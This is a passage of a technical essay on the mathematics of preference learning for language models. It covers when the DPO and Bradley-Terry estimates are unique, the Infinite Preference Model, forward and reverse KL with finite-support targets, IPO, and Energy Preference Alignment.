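Possible responses to a prompt differ far more than this. If a nonsense string's reward is 60 below that of a good answer, the string beats that answer about once in $10^{26}$ comparisons. When Han and colleagues applied the model to men's professional tennis in 2017, they removed the players who had never won or never lost. Developers can't remove responses this way, because the language model has to give every response some probability.

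*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) allows any pattern of comparisons and winning probabilities very close to zero or one. Its conditions for the MLE to exist use the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the data distinguish between nearby parameter values. Hong and colleagues describe these as the loosest sufficient conditions so far, and say that no work on DPO has studied how to apply them. The accuracy of the MLE also depends heavily on which items are compared. Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2022) note in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* that little was known about this dependence beyond a few patterns, such as comparing every pair or choosing pairs at random.

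These results all concern finite sets of increasing size. In reward learning, the set of responses is infinite, and any dataset leaves nearly all of them uncompared. The argument that the best rewards are finite also fails, because the range of rewards over infinitely many items can be unbounded even when every gap between neighbours is tiny.

### Responses that nobody compares

Hong and colleagues prove in Proposition B.5 that if some response $y^*$ never appears in a comparison and the DPO loss has a minimiser, then the loss has infinitely many minimisers.

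To see why, take any minimiser $\hat\pi$ and any number $c$ between 0 and 1. Multiply the probability of every response by $c$ and give the freed probability to $y^*$:

$$\tilde\pi(y|x) = c\,\hat\pi(y|x) \ \text{ for } y \neq y^*, \qquad \tilde\pi(y^*|x) = c\,\hat\pi(y^*|x) + 1 - c.$$

The new probabilities are all between 0 and 1, and they add up to $c + (1-c) = 1$. The log-ratio reward of every response except $y^*$ shifts by $\beta \log c$. Since $y^*$ never appears in a comparison, this shift cancels in every pair, and each value of $c$ gives a different policy with the same loss. With $c = 0.01$, the model writes $y^*$ at least 99% of the time, so a model can have the lowest possible loss while almost always giving an answer that no annotator has seen.

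For example, suppose there are three responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 1/3, and $\beta = 1$. People prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ 75% of the time, and nobody ever sees $y_3$. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the first two probabilities and is lowest when that ratio is 3. Every policy of the form

$$\big(0.75(1-m),\; 0.25(1-m),\; m\big), \qquad 0 \le m < 1,$$

therefore has the same loss, $-0.75\log 0.75 - 0.25 \log 0.25 \approx 0.562$.

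The RLHF objective has only one optimum, but that optimum depends on how good $y_3$ is. If $y_3$ is as good as $y_2$, $m$ should be 20%. If its reward is 5 lower than $y_2$'s, $m$ should be 0.2%, and if its reward is 5 higher, $m$ should be 97%. The comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_2$ contain no information about $y_3$, so they look the same in all three cases, and no method can find the right $m$ from them alone. A different loss can remove this ambiguity only by adding an assumption.

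The same problem occurs whenever no comparison links one group of responses to the rest, because one can then shift probability between the groups without changing the loss. The ambiguity disappears if finite chains of compared pairs link all the responses, at least in the idealised case where people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, all rewards and $Z(x)$ are finite, and we know the choice probability for every pair that can appear. A minimiser must then have the true reward gap for each of these pairs, and the chains determine every other gap. This leaves only an additive constant, which is fixed because the policy's probabilities must add up to one.

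This argument also works for infinitely many responses. Hong and colleagues write that nobody knows a necessary and sufficient condition for a unique MLE when there are infinitely many candidates. In the idealised case, the existence of such chains is a necessary and sufficient condition, although they do not state this.

Whether the condition holds depends on how developers generate the pairs. If both responses come from an ordinary language model, any pair could appear, and the DPO loss averaged over all possible comparisons has only one minimiser. Proposition B.5 applies to this average loss only if some responses can never appear, for instance because developers sample only from the most probable tokens. But it applies to the loss on every real dataset, because a dataset contains only finitely many responses.

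### Underdetermined likelihoods in DPO

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem *likelihood underdetermination*. The DPO loss does not change if the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses change by the same amount. Researchers have often found that both probabilities fall during training, so other responses become more probable. Guo and colleagues suggest that this happens because both responses start out far more probable than meaningless text, and parameter updates can reduce that difference. Once the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities is large enough, the gradient almost vanishes and the loss does little to raise either probability again.

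They locate the cause by splitting the loss into two parts. Let $\mu$ be the distribution from which developers draw the responses, and let $s(y)$ be the probability that $y$ beats a random draw from $\mu$, minus one half. Write $B(q)$ for a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. Leaving out the prompt, the average DPO loss has the same gradient as

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(B(\tfrac12)\,\big\|\,B(\sigma(r_\theta(y)-r_\theta(y')))\big)\Big].$$

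The first term favours responses that usually win, and the second penalises every gap between log-ratio rewards. If $\mu$ gives every response a positive probability, the penalty is zero only when the trained model equals the reference model. Standard DPO calculates the penalty only for pairs in the dataset, so it does not constrain the other responses.

The penalty does not use people's verdicts, so it can include responses that nobody has judged. Guo and colleagues prove that, if the resulting loss has an optimum, training changes the probabilities of all unjudged responses by the same factor $C$. The factor is above $C$ for judged responses that won more than half the time and below $C$ for those that won less than half the time. Nobody can calculate the penalty for every response separately, so the method combines all the unjudged ones into a single "hyper response", whose probability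 is one minus the total for the judged responses. This does not change the optimal probabilities of the judged responses, and in experiments the method performed as well as DPO or better.

In the example with three responses, let $\mu$ give each the same weight. At the optimum, the model must predict that $y_3$ wins half of its comparisons on average, which puts its log-ratio reward halfway between those of $y_1$ and $y_2$. If we choose the penalty weight so that the model still predicts a 75% win rate for $y_1$ over $y_2$, the probabilities of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are about 52%, 17% and 30%.

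This gives a definite value of $m$, 30%, but it is the same whether $y_3$ is excellent or gibberish. The method effectively fills in the missing data by assuming that unjudged responses are average and that the reference model's relative probabilities for them are right. That is a sensible default if the reference model already writes well.

### What comparisons can recover

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the distribution of comparisons and does not assume that people follow the Bradley-Terry model. It shows that the training loss is a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence between people's actual choice probabilities and the model's, where the average covers only pairs that can appear in the data. If some Bradley-Terry reward fits all of these choices, ideal training therefore recovers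 the right probabilities for those pairs, but not necessarily for others.

Pukdee and colleagues also measure how well the comparisons link the responses on which one wants to test the reward. Take any two candidate rewards $f$ and $g$. Their *connectivity degree* is the lowest possible value, over all such choices, of

$$\frac{\text{average squared difference between the gaps of } f \text{ and } g \text{ on compared pairs}}{\text{variance of } f-g \text{ on test responses}}.$$

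In the example, two rewards can agree on $y_1$ and $y_2$ but differ on $y_3$, so the connectivity degree is zero if the test includes $y_3$. The upper bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to this degree, so the bound becomes infinite. The size of the true reward gaps, called the *margin*, also matters because a small error can reverse the order of two responses with similar rewards.

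To test these ideas on real data, they trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. All the models used the same text representations from Llama-3.1-8B, and all faced the same test pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests, with labels from a separate reward model:

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity ($\times 10^{-4}$) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
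| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margin but the highest connectivity, and it did better than the two safety-focused datasets. UltraFeedback did best, as expected, since its training and test data came from the same source. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from that of other differences, such as subject matter. In Pukdee and colleagues' experiments with artificial data, low connectivity reliably went with low accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy.

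Even when the data determine a unique reward, that reward may depend on which pairs people saw. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the best-fitting reward depends on the model that generated the responses.

This can happen when people do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, as in the earlier example where 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the rest rank them in reverse. If many annotators compare only A with B and B with C, the MLE reward for A is about 0.41 higher than for B and 0.81 higher than for C. If they compare only A with C and B with C, A and B get the same reward. Ford's condition holds in both cases, so each MLE is unique, but only the first gives A a higher reward than B. Munos and colleagues avoid using a single reward by training a model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one people prefer.

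### Why the Infinite Preference Model has one minimiser

The Infinite Preference Model uses a different kind of data. Each data point is someone's favourite among all possible responses, a draw from $p(y|x)$. The model's estimate of this distribution, $q_\theta(y|x)$, has the same exponential form, with the log-ratio reward $r_\theta$ in place of the true reward. Training minimises the average negative log-likelihood, which splits into two parts:

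$$-\sum_y p(y|x)\log q_\theta(y|x) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ does not depend on the model, so only the KL divergence matters. *Gibbs' inequality* states that this divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It follows from the fact that $\log t \le t - 1$, with equality only at $t = 1$:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{p(y)>0} p(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \;\le\; \sum_{p(y)>0} \big(q(y)-p(y)\big) \;\le\; 0.$$

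The first inequality is an equality only if $q$ equals $p$ wherever $p$ is positive. In that case $q$'s probabilities there already sum to 1, so $q$ is zero everywhere else and the two distributions are the same.

The loss is therefore lowest when $q_\theta = p$. Taking logarithms gives $r_\theta(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$. Since the policy $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_\theta/\beta}$ must sum to one, $C(x)$ must be $-\beta\log Z(x)$, and the policy is the solution to the RLHF problem. This is Theorem B.4 of Hong and colleagues. The policy is unique, although a neural network may represent it with many parameter values.

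In the three-response example, suppose $y_1$ is the favourite 75% of the time, $y_2$ 25% of the time and $y_3$ never. The policy $(0.75(1-m), 0.25(1-m), m)$ now has a loss of $0.562 - \log(1-m)$, which is lowest at $m = 0$, whereas the DPO loss was the same for every $m$. Any probability the model gives $y_3$ makes the observed favourites less likely, because the normaliser includes $y_3$ even though it never appears in the data.

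The proof works because the normaliser sums over every possible response. Hong and colleagues say it works because there are infinitely many responses in the sum, but it works just as well in the example, which has only three.

The theorem doesn't require a finite preferred set either. The normaliser and $H(p)$ do have to be finite. If $H(p)$ were infinite, even the correct distribution would have an infinite loss. The earlier example with two tokens and a reward of minus the length has an infinite preferred set, but its normaliser is finite and its entropy is about 4.1, so the minimiser is still unique. B.1 and B.2 are a convenient way to meet both requirements, since the entropy of a distribution over $K$ responses is at most $\log K$.

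### Comparing the models on equal terms

Theorem B.4 assumes that we know the entire distribution $p(y|x)$, while in Proposition B.5 we know nothing about $y^*$. Most of the Infinite Preference Model's advantage comes from this difference in information.

With similar information, the Bradley-Terry model also gives a unique answer. If we know which responses are in $D(x)$, and chains of comparisons with known choice probabilities link all of them, then the comparisons determine their rewards up to a constant, and all other responses get zero probability. In the example, if we know that $D(x)$ contains only $y_1$ and $y_2$, then $m = 0$ and DPO's only minimiser is $(0.75, 0.25, 0)$, as in the Infinite Preference Model. However, B.1 states only that $D(x)$ is finite, not which responses are in it.

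The theorem also says little about what happens with a limited amount of data. Suppose $N$ people each name their favourite response to a prompt, and $n_y$ of them name $y$. If the model can adjust every response's reward separately, Gibbs' inequality shows that the likelihood is highest when

$$q(y|x) = \frac{n_y}{N}.$$

The MLE puts all the probability on responses that someone has named as a favourite and gives every other response a reward of minus infinity. If $D(x)$ has 1,000 equally popular members and 100 people name their favourites, at least 900 members get zero probability. If each prompt had only one named favourite, the trained model would always repeat that response.

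If all rewards must be finite, there is no MLE, because lowering the rewards of unnamed responses always increases the likelihood. The Bradley-Terry model also has no finite MLE when one group of responses wins every comparison with the rest. Both models therefore need some way to generalise from the responses in the data to others. The convergence result of Sun and colleagues relies on structure shared between responses, since their reward models use numerical representations of the text.

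The case for the new model is stronger given how the two losses treat unseen responses. The new model's loss pushes their rewards down, and the DPO loss does not. Lowering these rewards is nearly always right because almost all unseen responses are nonsense, though it also penalises the good ones. Hong and colleagues tested DPO on answers written for other prompts, which are almost certainly worse than the rejected answers in the dataset. After training, the log-ratio rewards of these mismatched answers were not much lower than those of the rejected ones.

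Hong and colleagues are also right that the usual justification of DPO has a gap. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO solves the RLHF problem if the MLE is unique, but real datasets don't ensure this. The comparisons would also have to link the responses to each of infinitely many possible prompts. Theorem B.4 covers every prompt, as long as the normaliser and the entropy are finite. Hong and colleagues claim only that an accurate MLE of their model would solve the RLHF problem, and they acknowledge that their practical training loss approximates it.

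## What zero probability outside the preferred set does to training

Theorem B.4 shows that there is one best policy, whose log-ratio reward equals the true reward plus a constant. Under Assumption B.2, the true reward is minus infinity for every response outside the preferred set $D(x)$, so this policy must give those responses zero probability, which an ordinary language model can't do.

### Why a language model never reaches zero

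Before each token, a language model computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. A function called the *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

The exponential of any finite score is positive, so every token has a positive probability. The probability of a finite response is a product of finitely many token probabilities, so it is positive too. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a token whose score is 30 below the highest still has a probability of at least $e^{-30}/50{,}000$, or about $2 \times 10^{-18}$. Ten such tokens in a row have a probability above $10^{-178}$. Training can lower the scores without limit, but they stay finite, so the model can come arbitrarily close to a target with finite support but never equal it.

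Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, point out that fine-tuning alone, including DPO, can never reduce the probability of a response to zero if the original model could write it. Nonzero probability is useful in the reference model because, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes, the log-ratio reward is undefined wherever that model's probability is zero.

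Developers can produce exact zeros by blocking tokens while the model writes, but this distorts the other probabilities. Kim and colleagues consider a rule against the token "bad". Suppose a model begins with A or B equally often, continues A with "bad" 90% of the time and "good" 10% of the time, and almost always continues B with "good". Among the texts that obey the rule, 9% begin with A. If developers block "bad" and rescale the remaining probabilities at that step, half of the texts begin with A.

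The model would miss its target in the same way if $D(x)$ were infinite, as long as at least one response had zero probability.

### An objective that is infinite for every model

The RLHF objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose a model gives one response outside $D(x)$ a probability of $10^{-100}$. That response contributes $10^{-100} \times (-\infty) = -\infty$ to the expected reward. The responses inside $D(x)$ can't offset this, because there are finitely many of them and none has a reward of plus infinity. The KL penalty can't raise the total either, because KL divergence is never negative. Since softmax gives every response a positive probability, every softmax model has an objective of minus infinity, however good or bad its answers are.

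The formula for the optimal policy still gives a valid policy, which puts zero probability on everything outside $D(x)$ and has a finite objective value of $\beta \log Z(x)$. If the reference model puts 0.1% of its probability on $D(x)$, all rewards inside are 0 and $\beta = 1$, the value is $\log 0.001 \approx -6.9$. But a softmax model that matches this policy except for a probability of $10^{-100}$ outside $D(x)$ still scores minus infinity, so moving it closer to the optimum never improves its score.

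### The two directions of KL divergence

The objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, as shown at the start. The infinity arises because this is the *reverse* KL, which averages $\log(\pi/\pi^*)$ over responses sampled from the model. That logarithm is infinite for any response to which the model gives positive probability and the target gives none.

The *forward* KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, averages $\log(\pi^*/\pi)$ over responses from the target. Responses with zero target probability drop out of this average. If the model has the right proportions inside $D(x)$ but leaks a share $\varepsilon$ of its probability outside, every response in $D(x)$ is too improbable by the factor $1-\varepsilon$, and the divergence is

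$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi) = -\log(1-\varepsilon).$$

Leaking 1% of the probability outside the preferred set adds 0.01005 to the forward KL, and leaking $10^{-100}$ adds almost nothing. But this penalty depends only on how much probability leaks, so it is the same whether the leak goes to slightly inferior answers or to gibberish.

### Targets defined by a yes/no test

Researchers have trained language models towards targets with exact zeros in another setting. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) proposed the target

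$$p(y) \propto a(y)\,b(y),$$

where $a$ is the original language model and $b(y)$ is 1 if a text passes some test and 0 if it fails. The target keeps the original model's relative probabilities among the passing texts and removes the rest. Its support may well be infinite, since infinitely many texts contain a given word, but its probabilities have a finite sum because they come from the reference model.

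Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, worked out how to train towards such targets with many different measures of divergence. In one experiment the text had to contain a particular word. The original model, a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, used "amazing" in about one text in 1,000 and "Wikileaks" in about eight in a million. Because the reverse KL is infinite for these targets, Go and colleagues could neither train with it nor measure it. They used three alternatives:

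- The forward KL.
- The *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts. For a leak of 1% with the right proportions elsewhere, it is 0.01.
- The *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. That average is positive wherever either distribution is, so the result is always finite. For the same leak it is about 0.007 on the scale that Go and colleagues use.

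Training with any of the three brought the model closer to the target on all three measures. Training with the forward KL gave the worst results, even when Go and colleagues measured success by the forward KL. A rare text that the target favours much more than the model does can produce a huge update, and they suspect this makes the training signal too noisy.

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 4,100 texts containing "amazing" and held back another 500 to check for memorisation. The results suggest that reaching 100% compliance came with overfitting to the training texts.

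Kim and colleagues later proved that if P ≠ NP, no training method can match these targets in general. P ≠ NP means that for some problems, a computer can check a solution quickly but cannot always determine quickly whether one exists. For example, a model might write a hard puzzle followed by an attempted solution, and a test might accept only correct solutions. A language model that matched the filtered target exactly would give positive probability only to puzzles that have solutions. Checking a puzzle's probability would then quickly show whether it is solvable, which contradicts the assumption.

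Their remedy is to train an approximate model and then, when using it, draw texts until one passes the test. If 0.1% of the original model's texts pass, finding one takes 1,000 draws from that model on average, but about 1.04 from a trained model whose texts pass 96% of the time. The method requires a test that a computer can run. A computer can check whether a text contains a given word, but nobody has a test for whether a response belongs to $D(x)$.

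Mathematical proofs do have such a test. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, with the correct proofs as the target's support. They used the *α-divergences*, a family that runs from the forward KL at $\alpha = 0$ to the reverse KL at $\alpha = 1$. For a model with the right proportions among correct proofs and a leak of $\varepsilon$, their formula gives

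$$\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

Putting 1% of the probability outside the preferred set adds a penalty of 0.02 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 0.10 at $\alpha = 0.9$ and 1.0 at $\alpha = 0.99$. The penalty grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, so $\alpha$ controls how strongly training discourages responses outside the set. In the Lean experiments, models trained with high $\alpha$ were right more often on the first attempt, while models trained with low $\alpha$ solved more theorems at least once in 256 attempts because they preserved a wider variety of proofs. No competing method solved as many theorems in 256 attempts as the low-$\alpha$ models.

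### An infinite sum at the start of training

The Infinite Preference Model might seem to avoid the problem, since its likelihood uses the forward direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta)$. But $q_\theta$ isn't the language model's own distribution. It is a second distribution built from the log-ratio rewards, and its normaliser is

$$\sum_y e^{r_\theta(x,y)} = \sum_y \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

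Hong and colleagues start training from an exact copy of the reference model. Every ratio is then 1 and every log-ratio reward is 0, so each response adds 1 to the sum. Over an infinite response space the sum is infinite, which makes every $q_\theta(y|x)$ zero and the loss infinite, whatever people prefer.

B.1 and B.2 concern people's preferences, so they keep the sum of $e^{r(x,y)}$ finite for the *true* reward but not for the model's reward, which is still 0 for every string of gibberish. A cap on length makes the model's sum finite too. With the $10^{5107}$ responses that a cap of 1,000 tokens allows, the loss starts at about 11,760 for every favourite.

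Without a cap, training would have to make the log-ratio rewards fall on average by at least 11.8 per added token, the rate calculated earlier for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Hong and colleagues set $\beta = 0.01$ in their main comparisons, so the logarithm of the probability ratio would have to fall by about 1,180 per token. The ratio itself would then shrink by a factor of about $10^{511}$ per token, far more than in any usable language model.

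If the sum weighted each response by its reference probability, it would equal exactly 1 at the start of training. Hong and colleagues leave out the weights and, in practice, replace the infinite sum with a short one over the chosen response, one or more rejected responses and some responses written for other prompts, so the infinity never arises in their training code.

### Comparisons with a certain winner

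Under B.2, if an annotator compares a response in $D(x)$ with one outside it, the reward gap is infinite and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the first wins with certainty. If the annotator picks the second, the model assigns probability zero to that judgment and therefore to the whole dataset. If annotators make one mistake in 10,000 comparisons, a dataset of 170,000 pairs contains about 17 mistakes, and any one of them makes the data impossible under the model if it ranks a response outside $D(x)$ above one inside it.

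When both responses are outside $D(x)$, both have zero probability, so the odds between them are undefined. But annotators often rank bad answers against each other, and those rankings go into the dataset like any others.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, analysed what happens in training when one response $y$ is always preferred to another, $y'$. The Bradley-Terry model then needs an infinite reward gap between them, and the optimal policy gives $y'$ zero probability however large the KL penalty's weight $\beta$ is. The penalty, which is meant to keep the model near the reference, therefore has no effect on the pair.

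They regard this as overfitting, because a small dataset makes preferences look more certain than they are. If people prefer $y$ 80% of the time, three annotators will all choose it about 51% of the time. With only one annotator, the observed preference is always 100% for one response. Training a separate reward model reduces the problem, because in practice the model underfits and never reaches infinite rewards. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

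Under B.2, however, the gap should be infinite when the winner is in $D(x)$ and the loser isn't, and finite when both are in $D(x)$. The data don't show which case applies.

In identity preference optimisation (*IPO*), Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replace the reward with $g(y)$, the probability that $y$ beats a random response from the distribution that supplied the data. The optimal policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{g(y)/\beta}$. If the reference model and the data distribution both give two responses probability 1/2 each, and the first always beats the second, then $g$ is 3/4 for the first and 1/4 for the second. The optimal policy produces the first with probability $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$, which is 51% for $\beta = 10$, 62% for $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% for $\beta = 0.1$. The optimum for DPO is 100% in all three cases. When Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained small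 policies on three options with a consistent ranking, DPO converged on the top option at every $\beta$, while IPO stayed near the reference when $\beta$ was large.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues work with finitely many responses, but their formula extends easily to infinitely many. Because $g$ lies between 0 and 1, the normaliser lies between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$ if the reference probabilities add up to one. IPO therefore does not need a finite-support assumption, and every response with positive probability under the reference model keeps a positive probability.

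The effect on real language models is less clear. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared DPO's logistic loss with IPO's squared loss and several others on a summarisation task. When a pair's winner is certain, the logistic loss keeps widening the gap, while the squared loss pulls it back once it passes a set value. Yet all the losses reached a similar balance between quality and distance from the reference model, at different values of $\beta$. Tang and colleagues observe that human preferences are almost never certain. But in a dataset with one verdict per pair, every preference looks certain, so the limits on the gaps must come from shared parameters and from stopping training early.

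In Hong and colleagues' tests, IPO scored 7.31 out of 10 and DPO scored 7.55 on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 scores. They used the same $\beta$ for both, which may have put IPO at a disadvantage, because Tang and colleagues found that the best $\beta$ differs between losses.

### Nearly certain preferences

Replacing certainty with near-certainty makes all the probabilities well defined, but the Bradley-Terry model is then very sensitive to small differences between them, as noted earlier. For three options $i$, $j$ and $k$, *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* calculates how fast the predicted chance that $i$ beats $j$ changes with the chance that $i$ beats $k$:

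$$\frac{\partial p_{ij}}{\partial p_{ik}} = \frac{p_{kj}(1-p_{kj})}{(p_{ik}+p_{kj}-2p_{ik}p_{kj}-1)^2}.$$

If $i$ beats $k$ 99% of the time and $k$ beats $j$ 2% of the time, the predicted probability that $i$ beats $j$ changes about 22 times as fast as the first probability, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the first probability shifts the prediction by about 2 points. The paper proves that this rate has no upper limit as the probabilities approach 0 and 1.

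Suppose $i$ and $j$ are both in $D(x)$ and $k$ is a poor answer outside it. If $i$ and $j$ each beat $k$ 99.995% of the time, the model implies that they are equally good. If $j$'s rate drops to 99.99%, the model implies that $i$ beats $j$ 67% of the time. If both rates are exactly 100%, the odds between $i$ and $j$ become infinity times zero, which is undefined, so the comparisons with $k$ give no information about how $i$ and $j$ compare. Comparisons with very bad answers are therefore a poor way to learn which of two good answers is better.

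### A large finite penalty

The simplest repair is to give responses outside $D(x)$ a reward of $-B$ for some large finite number $B$. Let every reward inside be 0, and let $m$ be the share of the reference model's probability on $D(x)$. The solution to the RLHF problem then puts the following share outside:

$$\frac{(1-m)\,e^{-B/\beta}}{m + (1-m)\,e^{-B/\beta}}.$$

With $m = 0.001$, $B = 10$ and $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.001 inside the preferred set and $0.999\,e^{-10} \approx 0.000045$ outside it, so 4.3% of the trained policy's probability stays outside. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential becomes $e^{-100}$ and the share outside falls to about $4 \times 10^{-41}$.

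Leaving 4.3% of the probability outside $D(x)$ is optimal because moving it inside would increase the KL penalty more than the expected reward. The optimal policy has an expected reward of −0.43 and a KL penalty of 6.43, for a total of −6.86. A policy confined to $D(x)$ would have a reward of 0 and a penalty of 6.91, for a total of −6.91. The untrained model's total is −9.99. These totals are all finite, so they can now be used in training to rank better models above worse ones.

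The penalty needed depends only weakly on how rare good responses are. To get the outside share down to 1%, $B$ must be about $11.5\beta$ when $m$ is one in a thousand and about $18.4\beta$ when it is one in a million. But a fixed penalty can still be far too small when good responses are rare. Go and colleagues also trained towards a target based on a reward of 1 for texts containing the required word and 0 for all others, which amounts to $B = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value in their sentiment experiments, 96% of the target's texts would contain "amazing" but only 15% would contain "Wikileaks".

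IPO penalizes responses outside $D(x)$ much less. If every response in $D(x)$ always beats every response outside, the average $g$ inside is exactly 0.5 higher than the average outside, regardless of which distribution the data came from. If we ignore differences within each group, $\beta$ would have to be 0.05 to leave the same 4.3% outside.

The share outside $D(x)$ depends only on $B/\beta$, so either raising $B$ or lowering $\beta$ reduces it. Raising $B$ doesn't change the proportions inside $D(x)$, but lowering $\beta$ shifts probability toward the better responses there if their rewards differ. In the earlier example of two responses with rewards 1 and 0, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 raised the better one's share from 73% to more than 99.99%.

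With a yes/no reward, this difference disappears, and Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the optimal policy approaches the filtered target as $\beta$ goes to zero. They also show why training may not reach that target. As $\beta$ shrinks, the reward term dominates the updates, and the model tends to settle on a few correct answers even though the target contains many. A very large $B$ could have the same effect while the model still writes many responses outside $D(x)$.

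With a finite penalty, every pair of responses has finite odds. With $B = 10$, a response in $D(x)$ with reward 0 beats one outside 99.995% of the time, and a mistaken verdict adds about 10 to the loss instead of infinity. A reward of $-B + u(y)$ can also rank the responses outside $D(x)$, where $u(y)$ measures how good each is relative to the others. The gap between two of them is $u(y) - u(y')$ for any $B$, so their odds don't change as $B$ goes to infinity. It is more useful to read the arrow in B.2 as this limit than as a reward equal to minus infinity.

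Hong and colleagues list label smoothing among the known modifications of DPO. It limits the gaps even when $D(x)$ is unknown, by treating each verdict as having a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is 1%, the best gap for a pair with a unanimous winner is $\log 99 \approx 4.6$. For the best gap to be 10, the chance would have to be about one in 22,000.

The finite penalty works in the RLHF objective only because of the reference weights. It does not fix the Infinite Preference Model, where infinitely many responses with a reward of $-B$ still have an infinite total weight.

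## Estimating the reward from preferred and rejected samples

The Infinite Preference Model's loss is infinite at the start of training, so Hong and colleagues train with a substitute, *Energy Preference Alignment* (EPA), which replaces the sum over every possible response with a few terms.

### A finite contrast

For each prompt, EPA takes the chosen response $y_w$ and a few worse responses, the *negatives*. Its loss is

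$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EPA}} = -\log \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_w)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_w)} + \sum_{y \in S} e^{r_\theta(x,y)} + \sum_{y \in W} e^{r_\theta(x,y)}},$$

averaged over the dataset, where $r_\theta$ is the log-ratio reward. The set $S$ contains *strong negatives*, which are rejected answers to the same prompt. The set $W$ contains *weak negatives*, which are answers to other prompts. For example, a reply about boiling eggs can serve as a weak negative for a question about tax law. Weak negatives need no extra data, because training handles prompts in batches and each prompt can borrow answers from the others in its batch. The model still has to score every borrowed answer as a reply to the new prompt, and Hong and colleagues call the extra computation and memory a major handicap.

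With one strong and two weak negatives, the log-ratio rewards of the preferred response and the three negatives all start at 0, so the loss starts at $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. This is far below the earlier figure of 11,760 for the full sum under a length cap. With one strong negative and no weak ones, the EPA loss is the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l))$.

Each update lowers a negative's reward in proportion to its share of the denominator. Suppose the chosen response has a reward of 1, the rejected one has 0 and two weak negatives have −4 each. The rejected response accounts for 27% of the denominator and each weak negative for 0.5%, so the weak negatives hardly affect the update. If their rewards were also 0, each would account for about 17%. Weak negatives therefore matter mainly while the model scores them too high. DPO has no term that corrects such scores, which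 fits the earlier finding that DPO left mismatched answers with rewards close to those of rejected ones.

### Energy discrepancy

Hong and colleagues justify this contrast with the *energy discrepancy*, which Schröder and colleagues had proposed in 2023 as a way to train energy-based models. Draw a favourite $y$ from $p(y|x)$ and disturb it at random to get some $z$, with known probabilities $p(z|y)$. The energy discrepancy of a reward $r$ is

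$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z|y)}\left[\log \sum_{y'} p(z|y')\, e^{r(x,y') - r(x,y)}\right].$$

Only responses that could have turned into $z$ contribute to this sum. The normaliser of the Infinite Preference Model cancels because the formula uses only differences between rewards.

Bayes' rule shows what the formula measures. Given $z$, the model's probability that it came from $y$ is

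$$q(y|z) = \frac{p(z|y)\,e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} p(z|y')\,e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

The expression in square brackets is therefore $-\log q(y|z) + \log p(z|y)$. The second term does not depend on the reward, so minimising the energy discrepancy amounts to predicting the original preferred response from its perturbed version as accurately as possible.

Suppose there are three responses, and $z$ names a pair made up of the favourite and one of the other two, picked by a coin toss. If the favourite is $y_1$ and the pair is $\{y_1, y_2\}$, the expression in brackets equals

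$$\log\big(1 + e^{r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)}\big) - \log 2,$$

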